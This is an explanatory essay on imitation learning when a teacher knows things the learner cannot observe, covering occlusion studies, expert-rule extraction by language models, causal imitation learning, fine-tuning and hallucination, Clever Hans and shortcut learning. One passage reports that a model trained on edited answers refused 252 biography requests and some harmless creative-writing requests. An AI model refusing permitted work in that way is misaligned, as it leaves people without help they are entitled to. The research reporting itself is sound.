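Sports scientists hide parts of a film to find out how players can tell where a shot will go before the opponent hits it. In *Expert-novice differences in an applied selective attention task*, Abernethy and Russell (1987) showed expert and novice badminton players film of an opponent's strokes and asked them where the shuttle would land. They stopped some clips before the racket met the shuttle and others at contact or just after, to find out when the useful information appeared. They also masked parts of the opponent, such as the racket, the racket and arm together, or the head, to find out where it appeared. Both groups depended on the racket, but experts also depended on the arm,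 which starts to move earlier in the stroke.

Evans and colleagues applied the same logic to mammograms by removing fine detail from the images or showing only one of the two breasts. The equipment for testing the mango sorter would be cheap. Thick gloves would remove most of what her thumb can feel, an orange lamp would make the colours hard to tell apart, and a nose clip would block the smell. If she sorts badly only when wearing the gloves, the robot needs a sense of touch.

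Occlusion can miss a cue when another cue gives the same information. If softness and smell both indicate ripeness, the sorter may do perfectly well with a nose clip and nearly as well in gloves, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that she uses neither. Hiding both at once would correct that mistake. A player may also do worse against an opponent whose arm is masked simply because the sight is strange and distracting, so experimenters also mask something irrelevant for comparison.

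### Where attention goes

Gaze gives an experimenter some idea of what to hide. A March 2026 study from MIT used gaze to look for knowledge that people had acquired without noticing. According to the MIT News article *How some skills become second nature*, 30 volunteers sorted more than 120 images into group A or group B without any instructions. Each image had one shape on the left and one on the right. A complicated combination of shape, colour and pattern on one side decided the group, and the other side was random. The volunteers more or less guessed for roughly the first half of the session, and then they improved.

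A camera tracked the volunteers' eyes, and sensors on the scalp recorded their brain waves (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). The two shapes flickered at different rates, too fast for the volunteers to notice. Brain waves synchronize with the flicker of whatever a person is attending to, so the researchers could tell which shape a volunteer was attending to, even if they were looking elsewhere. As the volunteers got better at the task, both their gaze and their attention moved to the informative side. In a survey, however, they said they had looked at each whole image.

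The researchers then showed volunteers maps of their own gaze and attention, and the volunteers' accuracy rose further. *Cognitive Reinforcement* (Armengol-Urpi, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the article, reports that people who saw their gaze improved more than an equally trained control group, so practice alone does not seem to explain the whole gain.

This is unusually direct evidence of an unreported cue, because the researchers had built the images and knew which side mattered. The task was also an easy test of the method, since the "experts" had practised for one session and the cue they failed to report was a location, which a gaze map can show. The map revealed the side but not the combination of shape, colour and pattern that decided the answer. The survey afterwards may also have understated what the participants knew, since someone who looked at both sides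 for half the session could honestly say that she had looked at the whole image. A question about a specific image from the end of the session, like those in the interviews with nurses, might have got a different answer.

Outside such a task, gaze records are weaker evidence, because people can look at something without using it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last one. Twenty failed to notice it, though 12 of them had looked straight at it. This also happens with what radiologists are searching for. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) found that radiologists' eyes had landed on most of the lung nodules they failed to report.

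People can also use something without looking at it. Michael Posner's experiments around 1980 showed that people who keep their eyes on a central mark respond faster to a light off to one side if they expect it there. Psychologists call this covert attention, and it's why the MIT team needed the flicker as well as the camera. A radiologist who gets a hunch from a glimpse of a mammogram hardly has time to move her eyes.

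Gaze records can miss differences in the information people use. When Abernethy and Russell tracked badminton players' eyes, experts and novices looked at much the same things, although the occlusion tests had shown that experts got more information from them.

Even when a person uses what she looks at, her gaze shows only where it is. A camera tracking a chick sexer's eyes would show that she looks at the bead, but not whether she is judging its size, colour or curve. Gaze is more useful for suggesting which cues to test than for establishing which one an expert uses, and this also limits its value as a training signal.

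### Letting a language model write the expert's rules

Regression and occlusion need an experimenter with a hypothesis. A language model can read hundreds of examples of an expert's work and generate hypotheses about what the expert is doing. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring for children in first to fifth grade.

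Cho and colleagues used real conversations that ended in a pupil's mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and described their method in three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking, which it did in eight steps. Then 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics replied to pupils' mistakes, using one of several guides or none. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring.

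| Guidance for the novices | Average points below the experts' replies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| Three steps that GPT-4o wrote from conversations | 0.46 |
| Eight steps that GPT-4o wrote from conversations | −0.09 |

The eight-step guide closed the gap, and its lead over the interview-based guide was statistically reliable. But almost all of that lead was in caring, and the two guides did not differ reliably on usefulness. The eight steps include beginning by acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending with encouragement, and about 60% of the novices with this guide opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

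The guide from the expert interviews also includes "Encourage the student", as one of about ten strategies to choose from. The model made it a separate step, in words that a beginner could act on at once. When the researchers limited the model to three steps, its guide did no better than the experts', although it came from the same conversations. So the format of the advice may explain the difference as much as any hidden knowledge does.

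Other results also count against the claim in the paper's title. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips for tutors from two university websites produced about the same overall scores as the guide from conversations, although the guide did better on usefulness. With two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores did not differ reliably between guides written with conversations and guides written without them, which suggests that these models could already tutor decently. With the best guide, GPT-4o's own replies scored higher than the experts'. Experienced tutors mostly ranked replies as GPT-4o did, so the scores are not arbitrary. But they measure how good a reply seems, and a reply can seem good without resembling what an expert would say.

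Cho and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a model can turn examples of expert work into useful advice, but less evidence that the advice describes the cues the experts used. To test that, somebody would have to vary a pupil's mistake and see whether the experts' replies changed as the eight steps predict.

### What written criteria leave out

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, asked how much of people's preferences any list of criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from jokes and short stories to code and academic papers, and records of which ones people had accepted, voted for or given prizes. For each of 42 tasks, they built three predictors of the outcome. The first used only programs that check properties of a text, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added written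 rubrics, such as "deliberate contrasts of image and tone", which a language model applied to each text. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and outcomes and also given the scores on the criteria.

Each predictor's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5. The articulability gap is the difference in score between the fully trained model and the written criteria. For stories on a Reddit forum, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.79. The criteria therefore accounted for 0.165 of the full model's 0.29 improvement over guessing, or 57%. This share was at least 85% for code, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% for humour, fiction and peer review.

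An incomplete list of criteria could produce such a gap, so the researchers estimated what further searching would add. If nearly every criterion found in a new round has turned up before, few are left to find. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate it would level off at 0.668. Better wording, stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria did not close the gap either.

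The full model could also have relied on irrelevant features, such as the time of day someone posted a story. Spangher and colleagues searched for such features and corrected for them, which lowered the full model's score on the Reddit stories from 0.79 towards 0.73. If 0.73 is the fairer figure, the criteria capture over 70% of what can be predicted instead of 57%. The gap remains, but its size depends heavily on how many irrelevant features the researchers found.

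Spangher and colleagues claim only to have ruled out a number of other explanations for the gap, not to have shown that it is tacit knowledge. They have good reasons to be cautious. Many of the outcomes are votes by crowds, which don't show what any one expert responds to. Experts' selections were the easiest to capture in words, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved. In academic publishing, the criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Spangher and colleagues connect this pattern with Collins's collective tacit knowledge.

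"Articulable" here means anything a language model can apply from a written instruction. That may include criteria no expert would have thought to mention and leave out some that people can easily name. When two people read texts that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria, they often found clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities, but a rubric that asks for "novelty" is little use to a judge who hasn't read earlier work.

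The gap is a reason for someone training a robot or a chatbot to keep the expert's actual choices rather than replace them with a written list of criteria. In groups of papers where the two predictors disagreed about which would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. But the full model doesn't show what it has learned. The part of its success that no criterion explains could come from a cue the expert uses but hasn't reported, or from a shortcut that nobody has checked for.

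## When the teacher acts on information the learner lacks

Even if an experimenter has established that the mango sorter goes by firmness, a robot with only a camera can't learn to sort as the sorter does, because a hard greenish-gold mango and a soft one look the same in its pictures. How much worse the robot sorts depends on what the sorter does with the information and whether the robot can get it some other way.

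### When a learner can match its teacher exactly

Mammadov and colleagues give a condition that is sufficient for a learner to have no imitation gap:

a ⊥ o_T | o_L

Here a is the teacher's action and ⊥ means "is independent of". Given what the learner observes, the rest of the teacher's observation doesn't change how likely she is to take each action. She may still perceive much that the learner doesn't. For example, the sorter can smell the fruit and hear the radio, but a robot that can't smell or hear can copy her perfectly if neither the smell nor the radio affects her choices.

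The teacher's choices depend on firmness, which is in o_T but not in o_L, so the condition fails for hard and soft mangoes that look alike to the camera.

In the earlier example, 70 of every 100 such mangoes are ripe, and a clone can learn only that proportion, however many demonstrations it has. If it answers "ripe" at random at that rate, it agrees with her whenever both say "ripe" or both say "unripe":

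0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If it always says "ripe", it agrees with her 70% of the time. So the robot that copies her habits more closely agrees with her less often. Out of 100 mangoes, the robot that always says "ripe" sends 30 hard ones to the shop. The robot that answers at random sends about 21 hard ones but also holds back about 21 ripe ones. Which robot is better depends on how much the packing house loses by selling a hard mango compared with holding back a ripe one.

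### Matching the result instead of the action

A learner doesn't always have to match the teacher's every action. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim ask when a learner can perform as well as an expert whose sensory inputs differ from its own.

They represent the situation as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They first delete every arrow that leaves the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the outcome is due to something other than the action's effects, typically a common cause. They then check whether some set of the learner's observations before acting blocks all of those connections. If so, the learner can copy how the expert acts given those observations and will do equally well. If not, the diagram can't guarantee that any policy learned from the demonstrations will match the expert.

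One example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The drones record each car's speed and position but not the tail lights of the car in front, which human drivers react to. The lights affect both what a driver does and what she ought to do, and nothing in the recordings can be used to correct for this. In a simple numerical version, the expert driver always earns a reward of 1. A learner that brakes exactly as often as she does in each recorded situation earns 0.5 on average, as does every other policy based on those recordings.

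A driver might speed up slightly whenever a favourite song comes on. The drone can't record the song either, so a clone can't match her from moment to moment. But if the song doesn't affect what happens on the road, a clone that speeds up equally often at random moments will do as well on average. Firmness is more like the tail light than the song, because it determines both the sorter's choice and whether the customer gets a ripe mango.

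Sometimes the learner can use the recorded data to match the expert's performance, even when the diagram alone doesn't guarantee that this is possible. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hidden factor influences both the expert's action and the outcome, and the expert succeeds 82% of the time. The data include an intermediate effect through which the action influences the outcome. From this, the learner can calculate that always taking one particular action would also succeed 82% of the time.

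The test is only reliable if the diagram is accurate, and a person has to draw the diagram. If an expert uses a cue that she doesn't report, the diagram will probably leave it out, and imitation that is bound to fail may then pass the test.

### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

A learner that lacks the teacher's information can also go wrong after it has acted. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns to predict recordings of the game, which show her choices but not what she knew.

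When the model plays the game, it can only choose at random. But in the recordings every opened box contained the prize, so once the model has opened a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The expert's choice was good evidence of where the prize was, because she knew, and the model wrongly treats its own random choice as equally good evidence.

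A robot that sorts mangoes by camera and then packs them could make this mistake. If it guessed that a greenish mango was ready, it would then pack it as a soft one, because every mango the worker had put in the "ready" bin was soft.

The error comes from one factor in the calculation. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next. If the expert chose the action, the correct way to update the probability of θ is

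P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is how likely the expert was to choose a if θ were true. If the learner chose the action without knowing θ, that factor should disappear:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, something the learner imposed on the situation.

Ortega and colleagues also tried a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that treats its own actions as the expert's can become more confident in an arm that has just paid nothing. It takes its choice of an arm as 6 to 1 evidence for that arm over any other, and the lack of a payout as only 3 to 1 evidence against it, so the odds that it has found the best arm double.

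This model settled on the wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. When the researchers treated its actions as interventions, all three runs ended on the best arm. Three runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the arithmetic explains the results. Ortega and colleagues note that neither more data nor a more powerful model removes the bias.

Language models can make the same error because they learn from text written by people who knew more than they wrote down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has to name a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model continues. In its training data, statements like this usually came from people who knew the answer, so the model may repeat the mistake and elaborate on it. The problem is smaller when the conversation already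 contains the relevant facts.

One remedy is to let the model act and have the expert say, at each step, what she would have done, but this requires an expert who is available throughout. Douglas and colleagues instead retrain the model on its own actions and their results. They prove that repeated retraining eliminates the delusion in a simplified setting and show improvement in small games. Chatbot developers already train models on their own outputs for other reasons, and that training may help partly because it reduces the same delusion.

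### When history reveals the hidden fact

A learner can sometimes work out what the teacher knew from what happens during the task. If all the mangoes in a crate are about equally ripe, and the robot finds out after each one whether it chose correctly, it will have to guess at first but can soon sort the rest as well as the worker does. But if each mango's firmness is unrelated to the last one's, the results from earlier mangoes won't help the robot sort the next.

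*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks of the first kind, in which the hidden fact stays the same for a whole episode. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner can eventually match the expert's average performance if its history identifies the hidden fact and its early mistakes don't do lasting damage. The guarantee doesn't cover those early mistakes, so the learner could still get the first few mangoes wrong.

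The learner also has to train on situations that its own behaviour produces. A common method is DAgger, in which the learner acts, the teacher says what she would have done in each situation, and her answers become new training data. Behavioural cloning trains the learner only on the teacher's own runs, so a clone that uses its history treats its past actions as if they were hers, which is the error in the slot machine example. As a result, it may repeat its last action. Developers of self-driving cars have noticed this with steering, braking and acceleration.

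Swamy and colleagues repeated the slot machine experiment with many settings and 2,000 rounds. DAgger-style learning matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Cloning matched her in some settings, but in others it picked an arm at random and stuck with it, which was right one time in five. A small change in how often the expert made mistakes, or in how often the feedback was wrong, could determine whether cloning succeeded. Cloning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, because her choices were then weaker evidence of the best arm and the clone gave less weight to its own choices.

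The researchers also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. In one task, the learner could tell only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving it the last five time steps made cloning worse on average, although those steps contained useful information. The extra history didn't hurt DAgger in the same way.

Often no teacher is available to comment on the learner's attempts, and the learner has only a fixed set of demonstrations. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) studies this case. In its example, a learner copies how an airline sets ticket prices. The airline's experts know about seasons and events that the records leave out. Operating costs also affect prices in ways that neither the experts nor the learner can see at the time. Because these costs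 affect both past and current prices, a learner that copies prices using the history mistakes the effects of costs for the experts' decisions.

The solution is to predict the current price from older history, far enough back that the costs then have nothing to do with the costs now. Shao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the imitation gap:

gap ≤ T² · (c·ε·ν + 2δ)

T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the error left after training. The factor ν measures how poorly the older history predicts the present, and c measures how much the unseen noise disturbs the task. The most important term here is δ, the part of the experts' extra information that the history doesn't reveal. More demonstrations can reduce ε but not δ.

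In a simulation of the ticket example, this method came closest to the experts, and cloning, with or without the history, did little better than acting at random. But when the effect of the noise lasted 20 steps, the method did only about as well as one that ignored the experts' extra information, because history that old is little help in predicting current demand. The method also assumes that the noise simply adds to the action and that someone knows how long its effect lasts, which the data generally can't confirm. Shao and colleagues say this makes it unsuitable for many uses in healthcare.

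### Demonstrating the search

The teacher can show the learner how to look for the hidden fact. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* tested this in its experiment with a block outside the robot's view. The team trained the same robot model on three sets of demonstrations and gave each version 30 trials.

| How the operator demonstrated the task | Correct arm | Picked up and placed the block |
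|---|---|---|
| Standing in the room and seeing the block | 50% | 33% |
| Using the robot's view, but already knowing where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Using the robot's view and searching before choosing an arm | 100% | 60% |

The operator shared the robot's view but also remembered the block, and that memory was still part of o_T. When the arm started to move, nothing in the recorded images explained the choice.

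When the operator made the robot lean over and look, the block appeared in the recording before the choice of arm, so the robot could predict the choice from its own images. It had also learned to lean over, so it could get the same information when working alone. The team estimates that searching improved the choice of arm by 27 to 64 percentage points compared with the second set of demonstrations.

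The evidence for better overall success is weaker. The rise from 40% to 60% is a difference of six trials, which could easily be due to chance. If every success required the correct arm, the robot succeeded in 10 of 15, 12 of 16 and 18 of 30 trials in which it chose correctly. Searching apparently helped it choose an arm, but not grasp the block.

An operator who already knows the answer has no reason to search, so she has to act as if she didn't know it. The team recommends keeping movements that gather information. Someone checking the demonstrations may be tempted to remove them as wasted movement, because leaning over to find the block makes the path longer, as a pointless detour does. There is good reason to remove pointless detours, since robots in another of the team's experiments reproduced about 90% of the extra distance in demonstrations that had them.

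Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, found that limiting the operator to the robot's view can help a great deal. Their small wheeled robots push scattered boxes into a hole. Each robot has only a forward-facing camera and cannot communicate with the others. An operator drove one robot with a joystick while watching either the whole scene or only the video from that robot's camera. Each set of demonstrations contained about an hour of driving. Every policy they tested moved boxes substantially faster when trained on the camera-only demonstrations, even though an operator with a restricted view may drive less efficiently.

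The restricted view had made almost no difference with the block. It helped here, probably because these operators didn't know where all the boxes were. They had to turn and look, so the demonstrations included searching without anyone asking for it. The comparison is based on a single operator and an average of three runs per policy, but the differences were large.

Matsumoto and colleagues also tripled the number of demonstrations from the operator who watched the whole scene. This helped some policies, especially when the workspace was crowded, but policies that had learned mainly among other moving robots gained little. The researchers suggest that finding better ways to collect demonstrations may be more promising than collecting more of them.

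### Teachers that can't use what the learner can't see

When the teacher is a program, its developers can control what it acts on. Mammadov and colleagues do this with a method called RAIL. Two networks turn the teacher's and the learner's observations into codes. Training makes the two codes for the same moment similar and codes for different moments dissimilar, so the codes keep only what both parties can observe. The teacher then learns a policy for the task by trial and error, with only its code as input. Afterwards the learner uses the same policy with its own code.

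In a task called Corners, only the teacher's observation shows which corner of a grid is the goal. In TunnelVision, the teacher observes all the squares around it and the learner observes only the three in front. An ordinary teacher can get through TunnelVision without ever turning to look. The researchers compared the learners' success on these tasks and a third, CollectHealth:

| Task | Cloning | DAgger | RAIL | Learner's own trial and error |
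|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 24% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 12% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 28% | 84% | 98% | 78% |

The ordinary teachers succeeded every time. When the learners had the same information as those teachers, the other methods matched or approached the teachers' performance, so the missing information seems to explain the failures. DAgger's poor result on Corners makes sense because a teacher that knows the right corner always recommends going straight to it, so its corrections never show the learner how to search.

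The last column shows that the learner didn't need a teacher on the two simplest tasks, which makes the result there less impressive. RAIL's real advantage is on CollectHealth and on a fourth task with a simulated running robot, where it scored 2,510 points against 1,824 for trial and error.

The researchers also checked that the teacher's code no longer contained the teacher's private information. A network used to predict the goal corner from the code was right 25.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Keeping that information out takes care. When the researchers let the teacher's reward shape the codes as well, the learner's success on Corners fell to 28%.

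Nobody can retrain a mango sorter in this way. She could wear thick gloves, but then she would sort only as well as a person can without feeling the fruit, and her demonstrations would lose the skill the robot is meant to copy. Restricting her view also wouldn't erase what she already knew, as the experiment with the block showed. If the robot has a pressure sensor, it would be better for her to guide it to squeeze every mango, including the ones she is already sure about, before it chooses a bin.

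### Facts that a language model doesn't know

People who write example answers for chatbots create a similar gap. Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly through supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning on text. Someone who writes an answer giving a minor painter's birth date either knows the date or has looked it up. The model has only the question and what it retained from earlier training. If that doesn't include the date, the model can learn to state a date whenever somebody asks for one. In 2023, John Schulman, one of the researchers behind ChatGPT, offered this explanation for why chatbots invent answers.

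In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also makes models give wrong answers to questions they previously answered correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this by fine-tuning a small model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand rose to 93% as it learned the format of the questions, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training included only known facts.

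To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught models the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. Both kinds were equally unfamiliar, so both should have reduced accuracy equally if the model was only copying a habit of answering. But a million realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and a million codes by no more than 4. The main cause therefore seems to be interference, in which learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about similar names such as Milan.

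This is good evidence that copied behaviour is not the main cause of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence about invented answers to questions the model could never answer, because the test included only facts the model had once known.

Kaplan and colleagues found two remedies for the forgetting. In self-distillation, developers save a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalise later versions for assigning answers very different probabilities from the saved copy's. This cut the forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. If the model doesn't need new facts, developers can instead freeze the parts of the network that mainly store facts. With those parts frozen, the model learned the format and forgot little, but got only 1% of the unfamiliar facts right.

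*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) changes the training answers instead. The method resembles RAIL but restricts what the human teacher has written rather than the teacher. It breaks each answer into claims and asks the untrained model five questions about each claim, with two attempts per question. If the model doesn't recall a claim consistently, another model removes it from the answer. If too little remains, a refusal replaces the answer.

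They tested this by asking a model with four billion parameters for short biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused four requests, and evidence supported 36% of the claims in its biographies. After fine-tuning on the edited answers, evidence supported 56% of its claims, but it refused 252 requests, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. Most of the refusals were for people the ordinary model had invented things about. The model trained on the edited answers also refused some harmless requests, including requests for creative writing.

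In another experiment, Becker and colleagues tested the copied habit more directly. They kept the questions and the 302 refusals in the training data the same, and varied only how many of the factual claims in the other answers the model already knew. When it knew all of them, the trained model refused 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, it refused 13, and when it knew none, it refused four. The refusals in the training data evidently had little effect when the other answers stated facts the model didn't know.

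The comparison is imperfect because answers made up only of unknown claims were also shorter. But it supports the idea that models learn to guess when their teachers know more than they do. The edited answers suit only the model whose knowledge the researchers tested, so they would have to question each new model separately.

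## When the learner picks up a cue the teacher did not use

In 1904, a Berlin horse named Hans was famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his foot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to calculate, read and recognise musical notes. A group of experts that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf examined the horse and his owner and found no deliberate trick. Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, then investigated what the horse was responding to.

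In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes asking the horse Hans the same kinds of question in tests where the questioner knew the answer and in tests where nobody did. For sums in the second kind of test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he didn't |
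|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. He struggled so hard to see the questioner that in 11 of the 102 tests nobody could be sure whether he had. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and more than a third of the tests with them were doubtful. Hans got 72% of those doubtful tests right, so anyone who counted them as tests in which he couldn't see the questioner would have concluded that he didn't need to.

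Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without meaning to. Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making the movements on purpose, and could make Hans fail by suppressing them. Observers described Pfungst's movements as "minimal, and often quite imperceptible".

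Von Osten believed instead that Hans could hear him silently speaking the question to himself. He tested this by blocking the horse's ears or covering his own nose and mouth. Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong under these conditions, and all 28 right when von Osten expected him to hear. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans often answered correctly with his ears blocked. Pfungst concluded that von Osten had fooled himself, presumably because his expectations affected how he moved.

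Von Osten got good answers by doing the arithmetic. But Hans's observation o_L included von Osten, whose head moved because he knew the answer. Testing Hans on new sums wouldn't have exposed the problem as long as the person asking could do them. A camera over a packing belt could create the same problem by recording the sorter's hand as it starts to move toward a bin. A robot could predict her choice almost perfectly from her hand, but it would have no basis for choosing a bin when she wasn't there.

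### Why a model prefers the easier cue

A model can learn to use a cue as a shortcut only if the cue is present in its input and predicts the teacher's signal during training. Many cues usually meet both conditions. Which one the model uses depends largely on how easily it can extract each cue, which researchers call the cue's availability. For example, yellow peel fills thousands of pixels, while softness may appear only as a small change in the reading from one pressure sensor.

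A small model shows how this works. Let c be +1 for a yellow mango and −1 for a green one, and let s be +1 for a soft mango and −1 for a hard one. The teacher's label is +1 for "ready" and −1 for "not ready". Suppose the colour signal reaches the model three times as strongly as the softness signal:

prediction = w_c · 3c + w_s · s

Both weights start at zero. Each step of ordinary gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its input, so w_c grows three times as fast as w_s. If every training mango is either soft and yellow or hard and green, training reaches zero error at w_c = 0.3 and w_s = 0.1. Colour then contributes 0.9 to the prediction and softness 0.1. For a soft green mango the model predicts −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, or "not ready", although colour and softness predicted readiness equally well in the training data.

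Now suppose that 4% of the fruit is mismatched and softness always gives the right answer. This model first learns what the two cues have in common. With enough training it shifts its weight to softness, but softness outweighs colour only after roughly nine times as much training as the first stage takes. If the developers stop early because the score looks good, the model will still sort mainly by colour.

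More complicated networks may not recover even then. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how well a cue predicted the answer separately from how available it was, and found that availability can outweigh predictive value. Its mathematical analysis implies that a network with one nonlinear layer will be biased toward shortcuts in a way that a linear model isn't. Image models in practical use also relied on irrelevant features more than the statistics of their data justified. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability by how closely a label matches the patterns that a given network learns fastest. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same explanation to robots that respond to a background texture instead of an object's shape and position.

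How available a cue is to the learner depends on its sensors and network, and this is hard for a teacher to judge. To someone holding a ripe mango, its softness is the most obvious cue, but a learner without touch sensors can't feel it.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) argues with an imaginary example that more information can make an imitator worse. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Both see the road, but the dashboard is masked for one of them. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes.

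The first network can predict braking very well from the light, so training does little to teach it about pedestrians. On the road, it brakes only after the light comes on, but the light comes on only after it brakes. The second network has to learn what made the driver brake, and it drives well.

In the intervention notation from the slot machine example, the mistake is to confuse P(brake | light on) with P(brake | do(light on)). The first is close to 1 in the recordings. The second, the chance that the driver brakes if somebody switches the light on by hand, is her usual rate of braking. Held-back recordings can't reveal the difference, because the driver's braking controls the light in those too. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light.

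De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, a car that has to get up a hill and a one-legged hopping robot, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They compared two sets of networks that learned from the same demonstrations, which came from programs. The sets differed only in that one also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen.

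All the networks predicted held-back demonstrations almost perfectly, but those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the other networks did but played the game worse.

De Haan and colleagues also report results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving data better than a network without it, but when it drove the car, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The researchers who ran that experiment did not test why, but causal confusion would produce this pattern.

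Each input either influences the teacher or doesn't, so n inputs give 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues first trained one network to imitate the teacher using any of these sets. At each training step, they hid a random selection of inputs and told the network which ones were hidden. They then needed evidence from outside the demonstrations to choose a set.

One way to find the true causes is to let the network act with different sets of inputs and see which set leads to the highest total reward. On the hill and hopping tasks, this method identified the true causes and brought performance close to normal within tens of attempts. In Pong and UpNDown, it removed the damage done by the extra symbol. The method requires a score for the outcome but no further help from the teacher.

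The other way is to ask the teacher about situations where the candidate sets disagree most. If one set implies braking and another doesn't, her answer counts against one of them. On the two control tasks, this worked with far fewer questions than DAgger needed. It failed on the Atari games, probably because agreeing with the teacher is an imperfect guide to playing well.

Both methods need inputs that correspond to separate things in the world, such as the ball and the symbol in Pong. Pixels don't correspond to things in this way, so for the games the researchers first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The remedy worked less well when they deliberately mixed up the inputs on the hill task, and they tested it only in fairly simple simulations.

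In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that separate inputs aren't necessary. They trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one hand to the other while six extra cubes sat on the table. When they removed the extra cubes, the robot's success rate fell from 89% to 23%. A version that searched for the useful image features by trial and error, much as in the 2019 study, succeeded 82% of the time without the six extra cubes.

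This is good evidence that the robot depended on the cubes, but weaker evidence of causal confusion. The six cubes had the same colours and positions in every demonstration, so the robot couldn't have used them to predict which movement came next. It may have used them as landmarks for locating the red cube, or the empty table may have looked too unfamiliar.

### Repeating the last action

The 2019 tests used the previous action as the extra input because real robots often receive some version of it. A robot with a memory, or one that sees several video frames at once, can usually infer what it has just been doing.

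A driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a network records her choice ten times a second. Of the 300 recorded choices, 299 are to stay put and one is to go. The rule "repeat the last action" predicts 299 of them correctly without looking at the traffic light. A car that follows this rule will stay stopped at its first red light even after the light turns green.

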